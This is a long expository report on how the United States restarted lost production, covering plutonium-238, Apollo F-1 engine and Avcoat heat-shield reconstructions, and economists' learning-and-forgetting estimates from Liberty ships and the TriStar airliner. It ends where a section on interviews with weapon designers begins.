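
Plutonium-238 is a different isotope from the plutonium in pits and has a civilian use. It gives off steady heat, which generators turn into electricity for spacecraft that cannot rely on sunlight. The United States stopped making it in 1988, when it shut down the last Savannah River reactor that produced it. The space program then used existing stocks and purchases from Russia. NASA began paying for a restart in the early 2010s, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee produced the first 50 grams in 2015, after a 27-year gap.

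Plutonium-238 production had the longest gap of the three but took the least time to yield a first good product, roughly four years. In its 2010 plan, the Department of Energy estimated that restoring production would cost only $75 million to $90 million. Only the first part of the production chain had lapsed, and much of what was needed to restore it already existed. The department had suitable reactors in Tennessee and Idaho, Oak Ridge staff regularly processed other radioactive materials, and Los Alamos had continued to turn the country's remaining plutonium-238 into spacecraft fuel.

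Oak Ridge mainly had to relearn how to process the material in quantity. In a 2017 audit, GAO listed this among the program's main difficulties, along with hiring and training workers and getting enough reactor time. Output grew slowly. In 2023 Oak Ridge sent half a kilogram to Los Alamos, its largest shipment since the restart. The target was 1.5 kilograms a year by 2026.

NASA also did not need proof that the new plutonium-238 matched the old in every respect, because chemists can measure its purity and the heat it gives off. Makers of Fogbank and pits cannot check their products as easily without nuclear tests.

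### Comparing the restarts

Restarted programs needed years to increase production after making their first acceptable items. Los Alamos produced an acceptable W87-1 pit in 2024 but does not expect to reach 30 a year before late 2028. Oak Ridge needed eight years to get from 50 grams to a half-kilogram shipment. Some of the delay comes from lost know-how, since workers have to learn to repeat what a few specialists did once, but much of it comes from waiting for equipment, staff and reactor time.

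In November 2026, the United States completed another restart and could make a specialized material for nuclear weapons for the first time in 20 years, according to NNSA's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026). The table below omits this restart because an agency's announcement of its own success is a poor guide to cost or delay.

The costs in the table measure different things, so they can be ranked only roughly. The Fogbank figure is only the overspending, the pit figure is the price of one building, and the plutonium-238 figure is an early estimate. The time to a first good product starts at the decision to restart, except for Fogbank, where it starts when the new plant opened.

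| Product | Gap in production | Cost | Time to first good product | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | 19 years (1989–2008) | $69 million over plan | About 2 years | Late plant and an unrecorded impurity |
| Plutonium pits | 18 years to the first W88 pit (1989–2007), then 11 to 13 years to the first W87-1 pit (2024) | $23.5 billion for the main Savannah River building | About 11 years for the W88, about 6 for the W87-1 | Floor space and equipment |
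| Insensitive high explosive | 21 years (1993–2014) | About $13 million | 7 years to first output; nuclear parts still inconsistent after 18 | A specification that may be too imprecise |
| Plutonium-238 | 27 years (1988–2015) | $75–90 million (2010 estimate) | About 4 years | Larger-scale processing and reactor time |

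## Engineering attempts to rebuild Apollo-era hardware

Most technical detail in the nuclear cases is secret, so the evidence mainly concerns money and schedules. NASA and its contractors have published much more about their attempts to rebuild Apollo hardware, including test results and accounts of samples that came out badly. This makes it easier to see what engineers can learn from old drawings and hardware, and what they have to work out again.

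### The lost blueprints

In 2000 NASA said that it had the Saturn V blueprints on microfilm at Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, which had managed the rocket's development. It was responding to a popular story that it had lost or destroyed the blueprints and could not build another Saturn V. A 1996 book by the planetary scientist John S. Lewis helped to spread the story, and some hoax theorists claim that NASA destroyed the blueprints to hide that the rocket never worked. The federal archives near Atlanta hold another 2,900 cubic feet of Saturn documents, according to Moon Hoax Debunked's *How is it possible that the Saturn V blueprints have been lost?* (2017).

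Marshall Space Flight Center (1965) reported that its repository already held about 2.5 million aperture cards (punched cards that each hold a frame of microfilm) and that it sent copies to 36 sites.

But the story that the Saturn V plans were lost is partly true, according to The Space Review's *Thunder in a bottle*. Its author had visited the archives near Atlanta and four others, and found hundreds of thousands of pages but nothing close to a complete set. No complete set had ever existed, because contractors kept most of the detailed manufacturing documents, and the makers of the first and second stages did not share theirs with each other. Contractors did not have to save anything after the contract ended unless the contract required it. They also scrapped the tooling, including the jigs that held fuel tanks ten meters across. Many of the firms that supplied parts have since closed or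 stopped making them.

The Saturn V's first stage had five F-1 engines, which the California company Rocketdyne built largely by hand under heavy deadline pressure. Workers fitted parts together and made small changes as they went, and much of this would be missing from even a complete set of drawings. Each engine therefore differed a little from the design and from the other engines.

Rocketdyne knew this, so when production ended, it compiled twenty volumes on the F-1 and recorded interviews with the people who had designed and made it, asking which parts were difficult and what tricks they had learned. Much of this was what Collins calls relational knowledge.

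In 1992 Rocketdyne proposed restarting production with the F-1A, a more powerful version of the F-1 that it had tested but never flown. It estimated that reopening the line would cost $315 million, a little under a fifth of the $1.77 billion spent developing the original engine (both in 1991 dollars). The estimate covered four test engines and a spare but apparently not the special test stands. Rocketdyne found 248 people with F-1 experience still on its staff and another 76 who had retired but were available. It also noted that it had resumed making engines for the Delta rocket in 1989, after a gap of 21 years. That restart has received very little study, possibly because it went well.

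NASA never ordered any F-1As, so the $315 million remains an estimate from a company that hoped to win the work. The number of veterans would also fall every year after 1992.

By the mid-2000s NASA wanted to return to the Moon and was again looking for Apollo veterans, this time to help it find useful documents in its own archives. In 2006 it began distributing the Lunar e-Library, a searchable disc of 1,100 documents. McMahan, Shea and Finckenor, who worked on the disc, describe interviews of one to four hours with 16 people from the Apollo era. The interviewers wanted to learn facts missing from formal documents and which documents were worth finding. With millions of cards on file, a new engineer may need a veteran's help to know where to look.

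### Firing a stored gas generator

Old hardware can fill some of the gaps in old documents, as a small group of young engineers at Marshall learned when they studied the F-1 engine. NASA was then designing the Space Launch System, its new heavy rocket, and was considering boosters that burned kerosene, but its younger staff knew engines that burned hydrogen. SpaceRef's *NASA Engineers Resurrect And Test Mighty F-1 Engine Gas Generator* (2013) describes how the group retrieved the F-1 drawings and data packages and took apart an engine that Marshall had in storage.

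The tools for opening an F-1 no longer existed, so the team made new ones. They scanned the outside of the engine by projecting stripes of light onto it and photographing how the stripes fell, then used the scan to design tools that fitted its bolts. Once the engine was open, they scanned the individual parts too. This gave them a three-dimensional computer model of the engine as Rocketdyne had actually built it.

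They then took the gas generator from a second F-1, which the Smithsonian had kept in almost pristine condition, and prepared it to run. The metal was fine, but the seals and gaskets had hardened or rotted. Plastics had changed so much since the 1960s that finding working replacements required a lot of chemistry. On January 10, 2013, the generator fired for 20 seconds at Marshall and produced about 31,000 pounds of force.

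A second series followed in February and March, run with Rocketdyne and Dynetics, a Huntsville engineering company. *Update on Risk Reduction Activities for a Liquid Advanced Booster* (Crocker, 2017) reports ten firings totaling 235 seconds. Crocker worked for Dynetics and had an interest in reporting success, but the results are specific. The generator burned steadily at every setting from 63 to 100 percent power, and its performance agreed with Apollo-era figures.

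The engineers successfully recovered know-how that had left a mark on the metal, such as the shapes of parts, their clearances and how they sat against each other. With modern instruments, they also measured things that nobody had measured in the 1960s. They learned something about Rocketdyne's standards from the main injector, the metal plate that sprays propellant into the combustion chamber. A worker had started to drill a hole in the wrong place, stopped, moved over and drilled it correctly, and Rocketdyne had kept the plate and would have flown it.

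That plate also shows the limits of the method. It proves that Rocketdyne accepted one particular flaw on one engine, but an engineer can't tell from it which flaws the inspectors would have refused. The team greatly admired the engine's thousands of welds, but engineers can't learn how to make a good weld just by examining one. The team also couldn't tell from the hardware whether its design was the best available. Rocketdyne had arrived at the injector's layout by trial and error, and its own engineers did not fully understand why it worked.

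The team had the drawings and advice from some of the original Rocketdyne engineers, so the experiment was not a clean test of what could be learned from the hardware alone. They were also refurbishing old parts, which is much easier than making new ones. NASA ran the project mostly to train its staff. A manager said in the NASA announcement that hands-on work would make them "smart buyers" of what industry had to offer, and the project seems to have been worthwhile for that purpose.

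### The F-1B

Dynetics and Rocketdyne hoped to sell NASA a new booster with two engines based on the F-1. The space historian Dwayne Day writes in *A mighty thunderous silence* that in October 2012 their team won a 30-month, $73.3 million contract to study the booster. They called the engine the F-1B.

The F-1B was a heavily simplified engine, and most of the changes removed the need for a skill that few people at Rocketdyne still had. One major section of the original had 5,600 parts, many of which skilled welders had joined by hand. The new version had 40, mostly castings and other large single pieces. The designers dropped the curved manifold that carried turbine exhaust into the nozzle, which had been among the most expensive components. They also planned to use a computer to control the engine's start. In the original, each step of the start sequence mechanically triggered the next.

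Rocketdyne did not need to learn how the old welders had worked if it could avoid the welds. Laboratories did much the same with the polymerase chain reaction when they bought a machine to replace an unusually skilled technician.

The best evidence for this approach is a printed injector for the gas generator. Rocketdyne made its core by selective laser melting, in which a laser fuses metal powder layer by layer, and saved months of machining. The printer was too small for the whole part, so the company had to weld on a manifold. Marshall fired the injector in September 2015 on the same stand as the original, using the original's valve and combustor, and the results matched very well. This test went further than the 2013 firings because Rocketdyne had made a new part, by a method that did not depend on the old machinists, and could compare it directly with the original.

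Progress on the turbopump, which forces propellant into the main chamber, was slower. Rocketdyne took apart one it still owned, scanned it and compared the scan with the surviving drawings. It also cast new turbine blades and a new housing for the oxygen pump. The next step was to run the turbopump and gas generator together, but NASA cut that test when its funding tightened a couple of years into the program. By then the design of the main combustion chamber was ready for manufacture, but no chamber had been built.

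NASA soon stopped studying upgrades to the Space Launch System, as Day recounts. It had enough leftover Shuttle booster hardware for the rocket's first eight flights, so it didn't urgently need a new booster. The F-1B ended because it had no buyer. The engineers had found nothing they could not make, but they had not yet reached the parts that had given Rocketdyne the most trouble the first time.

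### How the original engine failed

The history of the F-1 shows that a successful component test guarantees little. According to *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* (McCutcheon, 2021), a complete F-1 ran at its rated thrust for its full planned duration on May 26, 1962. On June 28, combustion instability in another test blew both fuel lines off the engine and destroyed it. Ten more episodes of instability followed.

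Rocketdyne needed about two years and 2,000 tests to fix unstable combustion in the F-1 engine. It tried 210 combinations of injectors and baffles (barriers on the injector that break up pressure waves). When one seemed stable, Rocketdyne tested it by setting off a small bomb inside the running engine. The disturbance died out within 45 milliseconds.

The oxygen pump was as troublesome, because each failure started a fire that destroyed the evidence. Engineers suspected the seals and bearings for months. Then in November 1963 a pump failed without catching fire, and they found a broken vane lodged inside it. Four of the earlier failures had occurred between 107 and 111 seconds into a run.

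The gas generator contains neither the main injector nor the pump, so the 2013 firings could not have exposed either problem. The longest lasted 55 seconds, while an F-1 in flight burned for well over two minutes. Testing the pump and generator together would have covered more of the engine, but not the main chamber, which Rocketdyne had redesigned for the F-1B and which would presumably have needed its own bomb tests.

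A reconstruction like this one can show that surviving drawings are accurate, that a component's behavior matches the old records, and that a new manufacturing process produces an equivalent part. It can't show that the whole engine will run, much less that a factory could build forty of them to the same standard. All 65 F-1s that flew worked, but Rocketdyne fired single engines 2,771 times during the program.

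### Avcoat

Work on heat shields has gone further than work on the F-1B because NASA needed a heat shield to fly. A capsule returning from the Moon enters the atmosphere at about 11 kilometers per second. Apollo capsules were protected by Avcoat, an epoxy resin containing silica fibers. The resin chars and slowly wears away, carrying heat with it. Workers used a gun to inject it into a honeycomb panel, one cell at a time.

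After Apollo, NASA focused on reusable tiles for the Space Shuttle, and the American industry that made ablative heat shields, which wear away in use, shrank considerably. In 2005 NASA needed an ablative shield again for its new Orion capsule. Textron, which had since bought the company that made Apollo's heat shield material, Avcoat, tried to make it again. According to *NASA Crew Exploration Vehicle, Thermal Protection System, Lessons Learned* (Venkatapathy and Reuther, 2008), the first samples were poor and production was very slow, but quality and speed had become adequate by mid-2008, about a year after the contract began. FlightGlobal reported that NASA had set aside $24 million for Textron to work on Avcoat and one other material.

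Venkatapathy and Reuther wrote that following a known recipe is "often not enough", because consistent quality takes a lot of experience in making the material. This lesson also applies to Fogbank. Recipes tend to change too, since some old ingredients are no longer available and others are no longer considered safe. Arc jets test samples by blasting them with very hot gas to imitate reentry, and the United States had three or four suitable ones, down from 20 to 25 in the Apollo era.

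NASA chose Avcoat for Orion in 2009 after studying eight materials for more than three years. According to Softpedia's *The capsule will reach the Moon by 2020*, Orion's thermal protection manager, John Kowal, said the biggest challenge had been making Avcoat that performed as it had on Apollo. An uncrewed Orion flew with an Apollo-style honeycomb shield in December 2014, and the restart looked like a success at that point.

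Lockheed Martin, which builds Orion, then changed how it applied the material. Workers had been filling the honeycomb's 300,000 cells by hand. The company switched to casting Avcoat in fewer than 200 blocks and bonding them to the capsule, which took a quarter of the time, according to David, in *NASA still investigating Orion heat shield issues from Artemis 1 moon mission*. The bonding methods and many of the technicians came from the Shuttle's tile work. Although Avcoat and these bonding methods had no record together, Stewart, Koenig and Harris, in *Thermal Protection Systems Technology Transfer from Apollo and Space Shuttle*, presented combining them as a way to reduce risk because each had a good record.

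The new shield first flew on Artemis I, an uncrewed trip around the Moon in late 2022. It kept the cabin at a comfortable temperature, but charred material broke off in 103 places. *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), a report by the agency's inspector general, says that some of the bolts through the shield also melted and eroded unexpectedly.

In December 2024, NASA explained why Orion's heat shield had lost pieces of its outer layer. Orion had returned by a skip entry, dipping into the atmosphere to slow down, rising out again and then making its final descent. Between the dips, the shield heated less intensely, so char formed slowly, but the Avcoat underneath was still hot enough to give off gas. Avcoat normally gives off some gas, which escapes if the material is permeable. Most of this shield wasn't permeable, so pressure built up until the outer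 layer cracked and pieces came away.

Engineers had tested for skip entry before the flight, but at much higher heating rates than Orion experienced. At those rates, a permeable char formed and let the gas out, so the samples passed. A few small areas of the flown shield were more permeable than the rest, and none of them had cracked, which was the main clue to the cause. NASA later improved one of its arc jets enough to reproduce the flight conditions and made samples crack on the ground. An independent review team agreed with the diagnosis.

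The false reassurance from hotter tests is especially frustrating because Venkatapathy and Reuther had given a similar general warning in 2008, 14 years before Artemis I. On slides headed "Key Lessons not to Forget", they wrote that a material's limits often do not appear at the most extreme conditions, and that some materials respond differently depending on their earlier heating. They were concerned with melting glass rather than trapped gas.

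It is debatable how far this was a loss of know-how. In The Space Review's *Artemis reentry* (2024), Amit Kshatriya, the NASA official in charge of the Moon program, blamed changes to Avcoat's formulation, the switch to blocks and a "dissolution of the understanding" of how to make it. But the return path had also changed. Apollo capsules took a more direct route, and the 2014 Orion, which used honeycomb Avcoat, came back more slowly than a capsule returning from the Moon. Nobody has put the original Avcoat through the entry that cracked the new version, so it is unclear whether a faithful copy would have survived it.

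It is also unclear whether Apollo's engineers knew that permeability mattered. Kshatriya's phrase suggests that someone once did. If they did not, permeability was like the impurity in Fogbank, which had its effect without anyone knowing.

For Artemis II, which carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, NASA kept the same kind of heat shield but changed the route. It limited Orion's flight after entering the atmosphere to 1,775 nautical miles, to shorten its time in the troublesome conditions. The limit ruled out about half of each launch window. Former astronaut Charles Camarda, who had researched heat shields, called the decision "playing Russian roulette", according to Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals*.

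The crew came home safely, and NASA found only nine spots of char loss. This strongly supports the diagnosis, because engineers had predicted the improvement from the change of route alone. It is weaker support for the decision to fly, because one safe return was likely whether the danger was one in ten or one in ten thousand.

NASA has given the next capsule more permeable heat-shield blocks. Artemis III will fly in 2027 but will stay in Earth orbit. In the 2008 slides, peak heating during a return from orbit is about a fifth of that during a return from the Moon. On present plans, the new blocks will first face a lunar return on Artemis IV in 2028, with a crew on board.

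### Carbon phenolic and its woven replacement

Probes to other planets can face far worse heating than Orion does. NASA protected its 1978 Pioneer Venus probes with carbon phenolic, a dense material made by soaking carbonized cloth in resin. It used the same material on the Galileo probe, which entered Jupiter's atmosphere in 1995 at about 47 kilometers per second. Roughly half of Galileo's shield burned away during entry, but the probe survived.

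The cloth began as rayon from Avtex Fibers, a Virginia company that closed in 1989 after years of trouble over pollution. Other rayon existed, but the choice of yarn affects the resulting carbon fiber and so can affect how the finished shield behaves under heat. NASA could not assume that carbon phenolic made from another yarn would perform as Galileo's had. It had some of the old material left, but using it for test samples left less for probes.

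Skill was also a problem. Manufacturers had formed the shield's blunt nose by pressing chopped cloth into a mold, and for decades after Galileo no planetary probe needed a nose of this kind. If a manufacturer had relearned the process with new yarn, NASA would have struggled to test the result because it had dismantled the facility it used to simulate Jupiter's atmosphere. Textron had an easier task with Avcoat because at least some arc jets could reach the heating that a lunar return requires.

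In 2014 NASA started a project to replace carbon phenolic with a new heat shield material called HEEET (Heatshield for Extreme Entry Environment Technology). A loom weaves carbon yarn in three dimensions, interlocking a dense outer layer that faces the heat with a lighter inner layer that insulates the probe. The manufacturer then adds resin. A HEEET shield is lighter than a carbon phenolic shield that does the same job. The industrial looms and commercial carbon fiber used to make it also have customers besides NASA, so the supply is less likely to end if one company closes.

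The loom limited the width of each panel, so a full shield needed several panels with seams between them. The seams took a large share of the work. This focus was sensible because, when Venkatapathy and Reuther's project tried Shuttle tile materials for Orion, small samples did very well but failed once the engineers tested them with gaps and seams. By 2019 the HEEET team had built a shield one meter across, put it through structural tests on the ground, and tested samples in arc jets. No probe had yet entered an atmosphere behind the new material, so HEEET had no flight test comparable to Galileo.

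### Copying, changing and replacing

These cases include three ways of dealing with the loss of a product. Textron tried to copy Avcoat, Lockheed Martin copied the material but changed how it was applied to the capsule, and NASA replaced carbon phenolic with a new material.

The main appeal of a copy is that the original's record remains relevant. But an exact copy is rarely possible, because ingredients change even when no one wants them to, and the people making the copy can't tell which of the old practices mattered. Textron's first samples were bad even though it had the recipe. A faithful copy also keeps all the expensive steps of the original, such as filling 300,000 cells by hand.

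Changing the design when copying old hardware lowers the cost, but it may remove something that nobody knew was important. People may also keep trusting the original's record after it no longer applies. Avcoat had never failed on Apollo, but that record turned out to be of limited help. The F-1B's new combustion chamber would have carried the same kind of risk.

Engineers who develop a replacement are not tempted to rely on the old record. They have to find every weakness themselves, which costs more at the start and requires somewhere to test. But even a good record can mislead. The Mars Science Laboratory, which carried the Curiosity rover, was going to use an established heat-shield material until tests for Orion showed that it failed under fairly moderate heating. The mission switched to PICA, a newer material. Venkatapathy and Reuther wrote that the mission would have had no alternative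 if the Orion project had not already been working on PICA.

Of the three, the changed copy has caused the most visible trouble, but that may only be because it flew to the Moon and back. Nobody built the F-1B, and HEEET had not flown when its project ended, so it is too early to conclude that replacing is safer. The Mars mission suggests that a program should start on a replacement before it needs one, which NNSA failed to do with Fogbank.

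### Did anyone need the old know-how?

SpaceX did not need drawings of the F-1 engine to build Starship, which produces about twice the thrust of the Saturn V. A skeptic could fairly say that the country lost nothing that mattered. The Space Review made a similar point about NASA years earlier, arguing that engineers building a new Saturn V would not want the original blueprints because they now have better alloys, better welding and computer-controlled machines.

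The objection is right about rockets. Any rocket that can send a very heavy load toward the Moon can do the Saturn V's job. Reproducing the Saturn V itself means building another one, or something so close to it that the old test results still apply. The United States lost the ability to reproduce it and, as far as anyone can tell, has little use for that ability.

Starship is weaker evidence that know-how in general can lapse without harm, because American companies never stopped building liquid-fueled rockets. SpaceX's earlier Merlin engine uses a type of injector that Apollo's lunar lander had used, and the engineer who led the Merlin's design came from the company that built the lander's engine. SpaceX's Dragon capsule has a heat shield made from a version of PICA. The company did not use the Saturn V's design, but it hired people from an active industry and used materials that NASA had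 continued to support.

SpaceX could also find its mistakes by flying. Starship's first test flight, in April 2023, ended in an explosion, and the company later lost several more vehicles. This is an expensive way to learn, but it works because everyone can see whether a rocket has reached space. Rocketdyne had learned the same way when it blew up F-1 engines on the test stand.

Manufacturers have a much stronger reason to reproduce the original when they can't test whether a replacement works. The Navy wanted the original Fogbank because nobody was going to test a warhead with a substitute in it. Plutonium-238 is the opposite case, because a chemist can measure whether a new batch is good. Heat shields fall between the two. An arc jet can reproduce only part of a reentry, so engineers rely on the record of earlier flights for the rest, and for Artemis I that record came from a shield built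 in a different way.

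## Production records that measure how fast organizations forget

The nuclear and Apollo restarts show what particular programs lost, but not how quickly they lost it. Economists have tried to measure the speed from factory records, mostly for ships and aircraft. Costs fall as a factory gains experience, so they look for periods when costs went back up.

### The learning curve

A factory usually needs less labor for each unit as it makes more of them. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, gives the standard example from aircraft assembly: the eighth plane takes 80 percent as much labor as the fourth, and the hundredth takes 80 percent as much as the fiftieth. Manufacturers call this an 80 percent learning curve. As an equation, it is

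C = C₁ × K⁻ᵇ

Here C is the cost of the next unit, K is the factory's stock of experience, C₁ is the cost when that stock is one unit, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. In the simplest version, K is the number of units the factory has made so far. Doubling K multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ, so b is about 0.32 for an 80 percent curve.

The classic evidence is a 1936 paper by T. P. Wright on the cost of airframes. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright was careful not to call the result a learning curve. Costs can fall for other reasons, such as better machine tools. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, studied American military production in the Second World War, when the war largely determined how much factories made. They found that production experience and general technical progress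 had lowered costs in roughly similar proportions. A closed factory that reopens can still draw on progress made elsewhere, but the savings that came from its own experience can be lost.

### Adding forgetting

If K is simply total output to date, experience can never shrink. To allow for forgetting, economists let part of it lapse each month:

Kₜ = λKₜ₋₁ + qₜ

Kₜ is the stock of experience at the end of month t, Kₜ₋₁ is the stock one month earlier, and qₜ is the number of units the factory made during month t. The retention rate, λ (lambda), is the share of accumulated experience that still counts one month later. A retention rate of 1 gives the ordinary learning curve. At 0.75, the factory loses a quarter of its stock of experience every month and has to make more units to replace it.

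Suppose a factory has 100 units of experience and then makes nothing for a year. At a monthly retention rate of 0.75, it keeps three-quarters of its remaining experience each month and ends the year with about 3 units (100 × 0.75¹²). At a rate of 0.96, it ends the year with about 61.

If the factory's first unit cost $100 million and its costs followed an 80 percent learning curve, each unit would have cost about $23 million just before production stopped. After the idle year, the next unit would cost about $27 million at a retention rate of 0.96, an increase of 17 percent. At a rate of 0.75, it would cost about $69 million, three times as much as before the stoppage and about the same as the third unit.

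The same equation applies to a factory that slows down without stopping. With steady output of q units a month, its stock of experience settles at q/(1 − λ), where each month's new experience replaces what the factory forgets. Holding the stock at 100 units would take 25 units a month if the retention rate λ is 0.75, but only 4 a month if it is 0.96. Running a line slowly therefore preserves much know-how only if the retention rate is high.

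### The Liberty ships

The United States built about 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design, during the Second World War. They suit this kind of study unusually well because many yards built nearly the same ship and kept monthly records.

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, related each yard's monthly output to its labor hours, its shipways (the berths where hulls take shape) and its stock of experience. The retention rate that best fitted the records was about 0.75 a month, which is where the 3 percent in the example comes from. They also found that yards that opened later started out more productive than the early ones had. Once a yard was running, it did not seem to benefit further from what other yards were learning.

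Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original records in the National Archives and found much less forgetting, and possibly none. Grubler and Nemet (2012) review such estimates in *Sources and Consequences of Knowledge Depreciation* and give Thompson's figures as a loss of 4 to 6 percent a month. At that rate, a yard would keep 48 to 61 percent of its experience through an idle year.

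The archival data let Thompson control for changes in what the yards were building. If a yard moved some of its crews from Liberty ships to tankers, its payroll would stay the same while its output of Liberty ships fell. An analyst who did not know about the tankers would think the yard had become worse at building Liberty ships.

Grubler and Nemet also cite a later analysis of Liberty ships by Kim and Seo (2009), who estimated a loss of 26 percent a month, almost the same as the original 1990 figure. Thompson's estimate probably deserves more weight than the 1990 one because it corrects for a known problem. Still, after decades of studying this one wartime program, economists disagree about whether a yard would have kept nearly all of its experience through an idle year or nearly none.

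### The Lockheed TriStar

In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) studied a single factory with better labor records. Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStar wide-body airliners between the late 1960s and the early 1980s, and Benkard had the labor hours for nearly all of them. The hours per plane fell at first, as the learning curve predicts. Then orders slumped in the mid-1970s, Lockheed slowed the line, and the hours per plane rose again, which an ordinary learning curve cannot explain.

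Benkard estimated that Lockheed retained about 96 percent of its experience from month to month, a loss of roughly 40 percent a year. High costs can cause low output, just as low output can cause high costs, so Benkard relied on changes in output with causes outside the factory, such as the oil price, which affects how many planes airlines want. Lockheed had also introduced a shorter version of the plane with a longer range, and experience with the original carried over to it only in part. Treating the two versions as a single product would have overstated how much Lockheed forgot.

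The TriStar is probably the best evidence that organizations forget, because labor hours per plane rose within one factory that was still making much the same plane. But the evidence comes from only one factory, where production slowed but never stopped.

### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between workplaces. Knowledge retention is lowest in businesses such as pizza franchises, where staff turnover can reach 300 percent a year. It is highest in engineering design firms, which keep old designs on file and lose only about 3 percent of their staff each year. Wind farms in California in the 1980s and 1990s had frequent bankruptcies and high turnover, and they lost half of what they learned in less than three months.

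| Industry | Estimate by | Monthly retention | Share left after a year without production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships | Argote, Beckman and Epple | 0.75 | 3% |
| Liberty ships | Thompson | 0.94–0.96, possibly 1 | 48–61%, possibly all |
| Liberty ships | Kim and Seo | 0.74 | 3% |
| L-1011 airliner | Benkard | 0.96 | 61% |
| Service businesses | Several studies reviewed by Grubler and Nemet | 0.50–0.75 | 0–3% |
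| California wind farms | Nemet | Below 0.8 | About 6% or less |
| Engineering design firms | Boone and colleagues | Above 0.99 | More than 95% |

Turnover probably causes forgetting, but this comparison isn't enough to show it, because pizza shops and design firms differ in many other ways, including how much they write down. Argote, Beckman and Epple found no clear effect of hiring and departures in the shipyards. Grubler and Nemet knew of no study that had separated the effect of people leaving from that of knowledge going out of date.

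Some published rates of "knowledge depreciation" come from patents and measure how quickly later inventors stop citing old ones. These rates, about 10 percent a year for American wind turbines and 30 percent for Japanese solar panels, reflect knowledge going out of date rather than being forgotten. An engineer who wanted to build an old device could still read its patent even if nobody cites it, so the rates are poor evidence of whether anyone could still make the product.

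Product changes also complicate the comparison. Bongers (2017), in *Learning and forgetting in the jet fighter aircraft industry*, estimated that the cost of an F-35A fell by about 9 percent with each doubling of output, a slower rate of learning than for the F/A-18E/F or the F-22A. The manufacturer builds three quite different versions of the F-35 at the same time, and Bongers argues that this reduces what workers learn from each plane. If experience with one version helps only a little with the next, a change in the mix can raise costs even if nobody has forgotten anything.

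Forgetting is hard to measure from labor records because it shows up mainly when production slows, and a slowdown also raises the labor cost of each unit in other ways. A manager who expects orders to recover may keep skilled workers on the payroll with too little to do, which raises the recorded hours per ship or plane. Economists can separate this effect from forgetting only with detailed records of who was working on what, which few factories kept.

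Even a large collection of records may not be enough to determine how fast an organization forgets. Lafond and colleagues tried monthly retention rates from 0.8 to 1 on wartime labor records, most of them for aircraft. The best fit was 0.91, which would leave about a third of a factory's experience after a year. But the share of the variation in costs that their model explained changed by well under one percentage point across the whole range. The records therefore gave little basis for choosing between 0.8 and 1, even though those rates have very different consequences for a factory that closes.

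### Rockets, destroyers and warheads

Experience affects whether a rocket works as well as what it costs. Madsen and Desai (2010) studied organizations that launch rockets into orbit and found that they learned more from failures than from successes, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly. A program that stops after a long run of successes may therefore be in a worse position than its record suggests, because much of its experience is the kind that fades faster. However, the study compared two kinds of experience within an active industry, and nobody can use it to calculate the odds that a rocket will work after twenty years without a launch.

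More recently, Su, Yang and Sweeting (2026), in *Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry*, modeled the American launch market. In their model, past launches make a company's rockets cheaper and more reliable, so a government that spreads its orders around gains competition but may give up some of that learning. They applied the model to the 2006 merger that created United Launch Alliance, among other cases. The paper covers how active launch companies build up experience, so it doesn't directly address what a closed program keeps.

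Companies that have to price a gap in warship production have relied on judgment. In a 2007 presentation on building destroyers, the shipbuilder Northrop Grumman said there was no statistical formula for predicting how much learning would be lost during a break. The usual tool, the Anderlohr method, divides learning into components, including worker skill, supervisor skill, tooling and methods, and experts estimate how much of each has been lost. Northrop Grumman considered the result "not defensible" and useful only when both sides had agreed to it. The company had a commercial interest in how customers price such breaks, but its complaint is hard to dispute because the Liberty ship estimates are so far apart.

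No comparable retention rate for nuclear warheads seems to be public. Estimating one would require labor records for individual units, which are secret, and a long production run in which output rose and fell, which the United States has not had since the Cold War.

### When production stops

A rate from ships or airliners would be a poor substitute for the missing one. Suppose the imaginary factory, with its 100 units of experience, sat idle for 19 years, as long as the gap in Fogbank production. At a monthly retention rate of 0.96, the equation predicts that the next unit would cost about four and a half times as much as the first. At 0.75, it would cost more than 300 million times as much. No restart has cost anything like that, so the equation must fail somewhere between a slow year and a gap of two decades.

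One likely reason is that the model assumes all experience is lost at the same rate, although workers' skills fade much faster than drawings do. Forgetting would then be fast at first and slower later. Records from a production line that slowed for a year or two mostly cover the early, fast period.

Experiments on individuals can include a complete stop. In *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, Bailey (1989) paid 35 people to spend four to eight hours learning to take apart and reassemble a mechanical device, then had them repeat the task up to 114 days later. Bailey measured forgetting as how much longer their first four attempts after the break took than their learning curves had predicted. Among the 31 people with usable results, the amount they had learned and the length of the break explained 71 percent of the differences in forgetting. How fast they had learned made no difference. These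 people had only themselves to rely on, whereas a factory also has records, tools and colleagues.

A bigger gap in the data is that economists measure cost or labor hours per finished unit, so every observation comes from an organization that could still finish one. A shipyard that forgot how to build ships would deliver nothing and drop out of the data. The equation cannot represent that outcome either, because repeatedly multiplying a stock of experience by 0.75 or 0.96 never brings it to zero. It would also have left out Fogbank's impurity, which was never part of anyone's experience.

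Production in the energy industry has sometimes actually stopped, but nobody has calculated a retention rate from those stops. Grubler and Nemet describe the French company AREVA, which went without a reactor order from 1992 until it began Olkiluoto 3 in Finland. That project ran at least three years late and 50 percent over budget. AREVA blamed its foreign partners, but a reactor of the same design at Flamanville, in France, was a year behind schedule after only a year of construction. Critics suspected that the company had lost its skill even in routine work such as the paperwork for concrete.

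Solar thermal power in California kept more of its know-how, even though no one built a new commercial plant for 15 years, the original builder went bankrupt, and the federal research program almost disappeared. National laboratories had carefully studied how the existing plants performed, and Grubler and Nemet credit their reports with preserving much of the knowledge of how to design, build and run large ones. The plants also kept operating, so a new builder could visit one.

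## Interviews and field studies among weapon designers

Economists have not estimated a retention rate for nuclear weapons design knowledge, but sociologists and anthropologists have spent years asking designers what they know and how they learned it. Much of this work responds to a 1995 essay in which MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that the world could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons.

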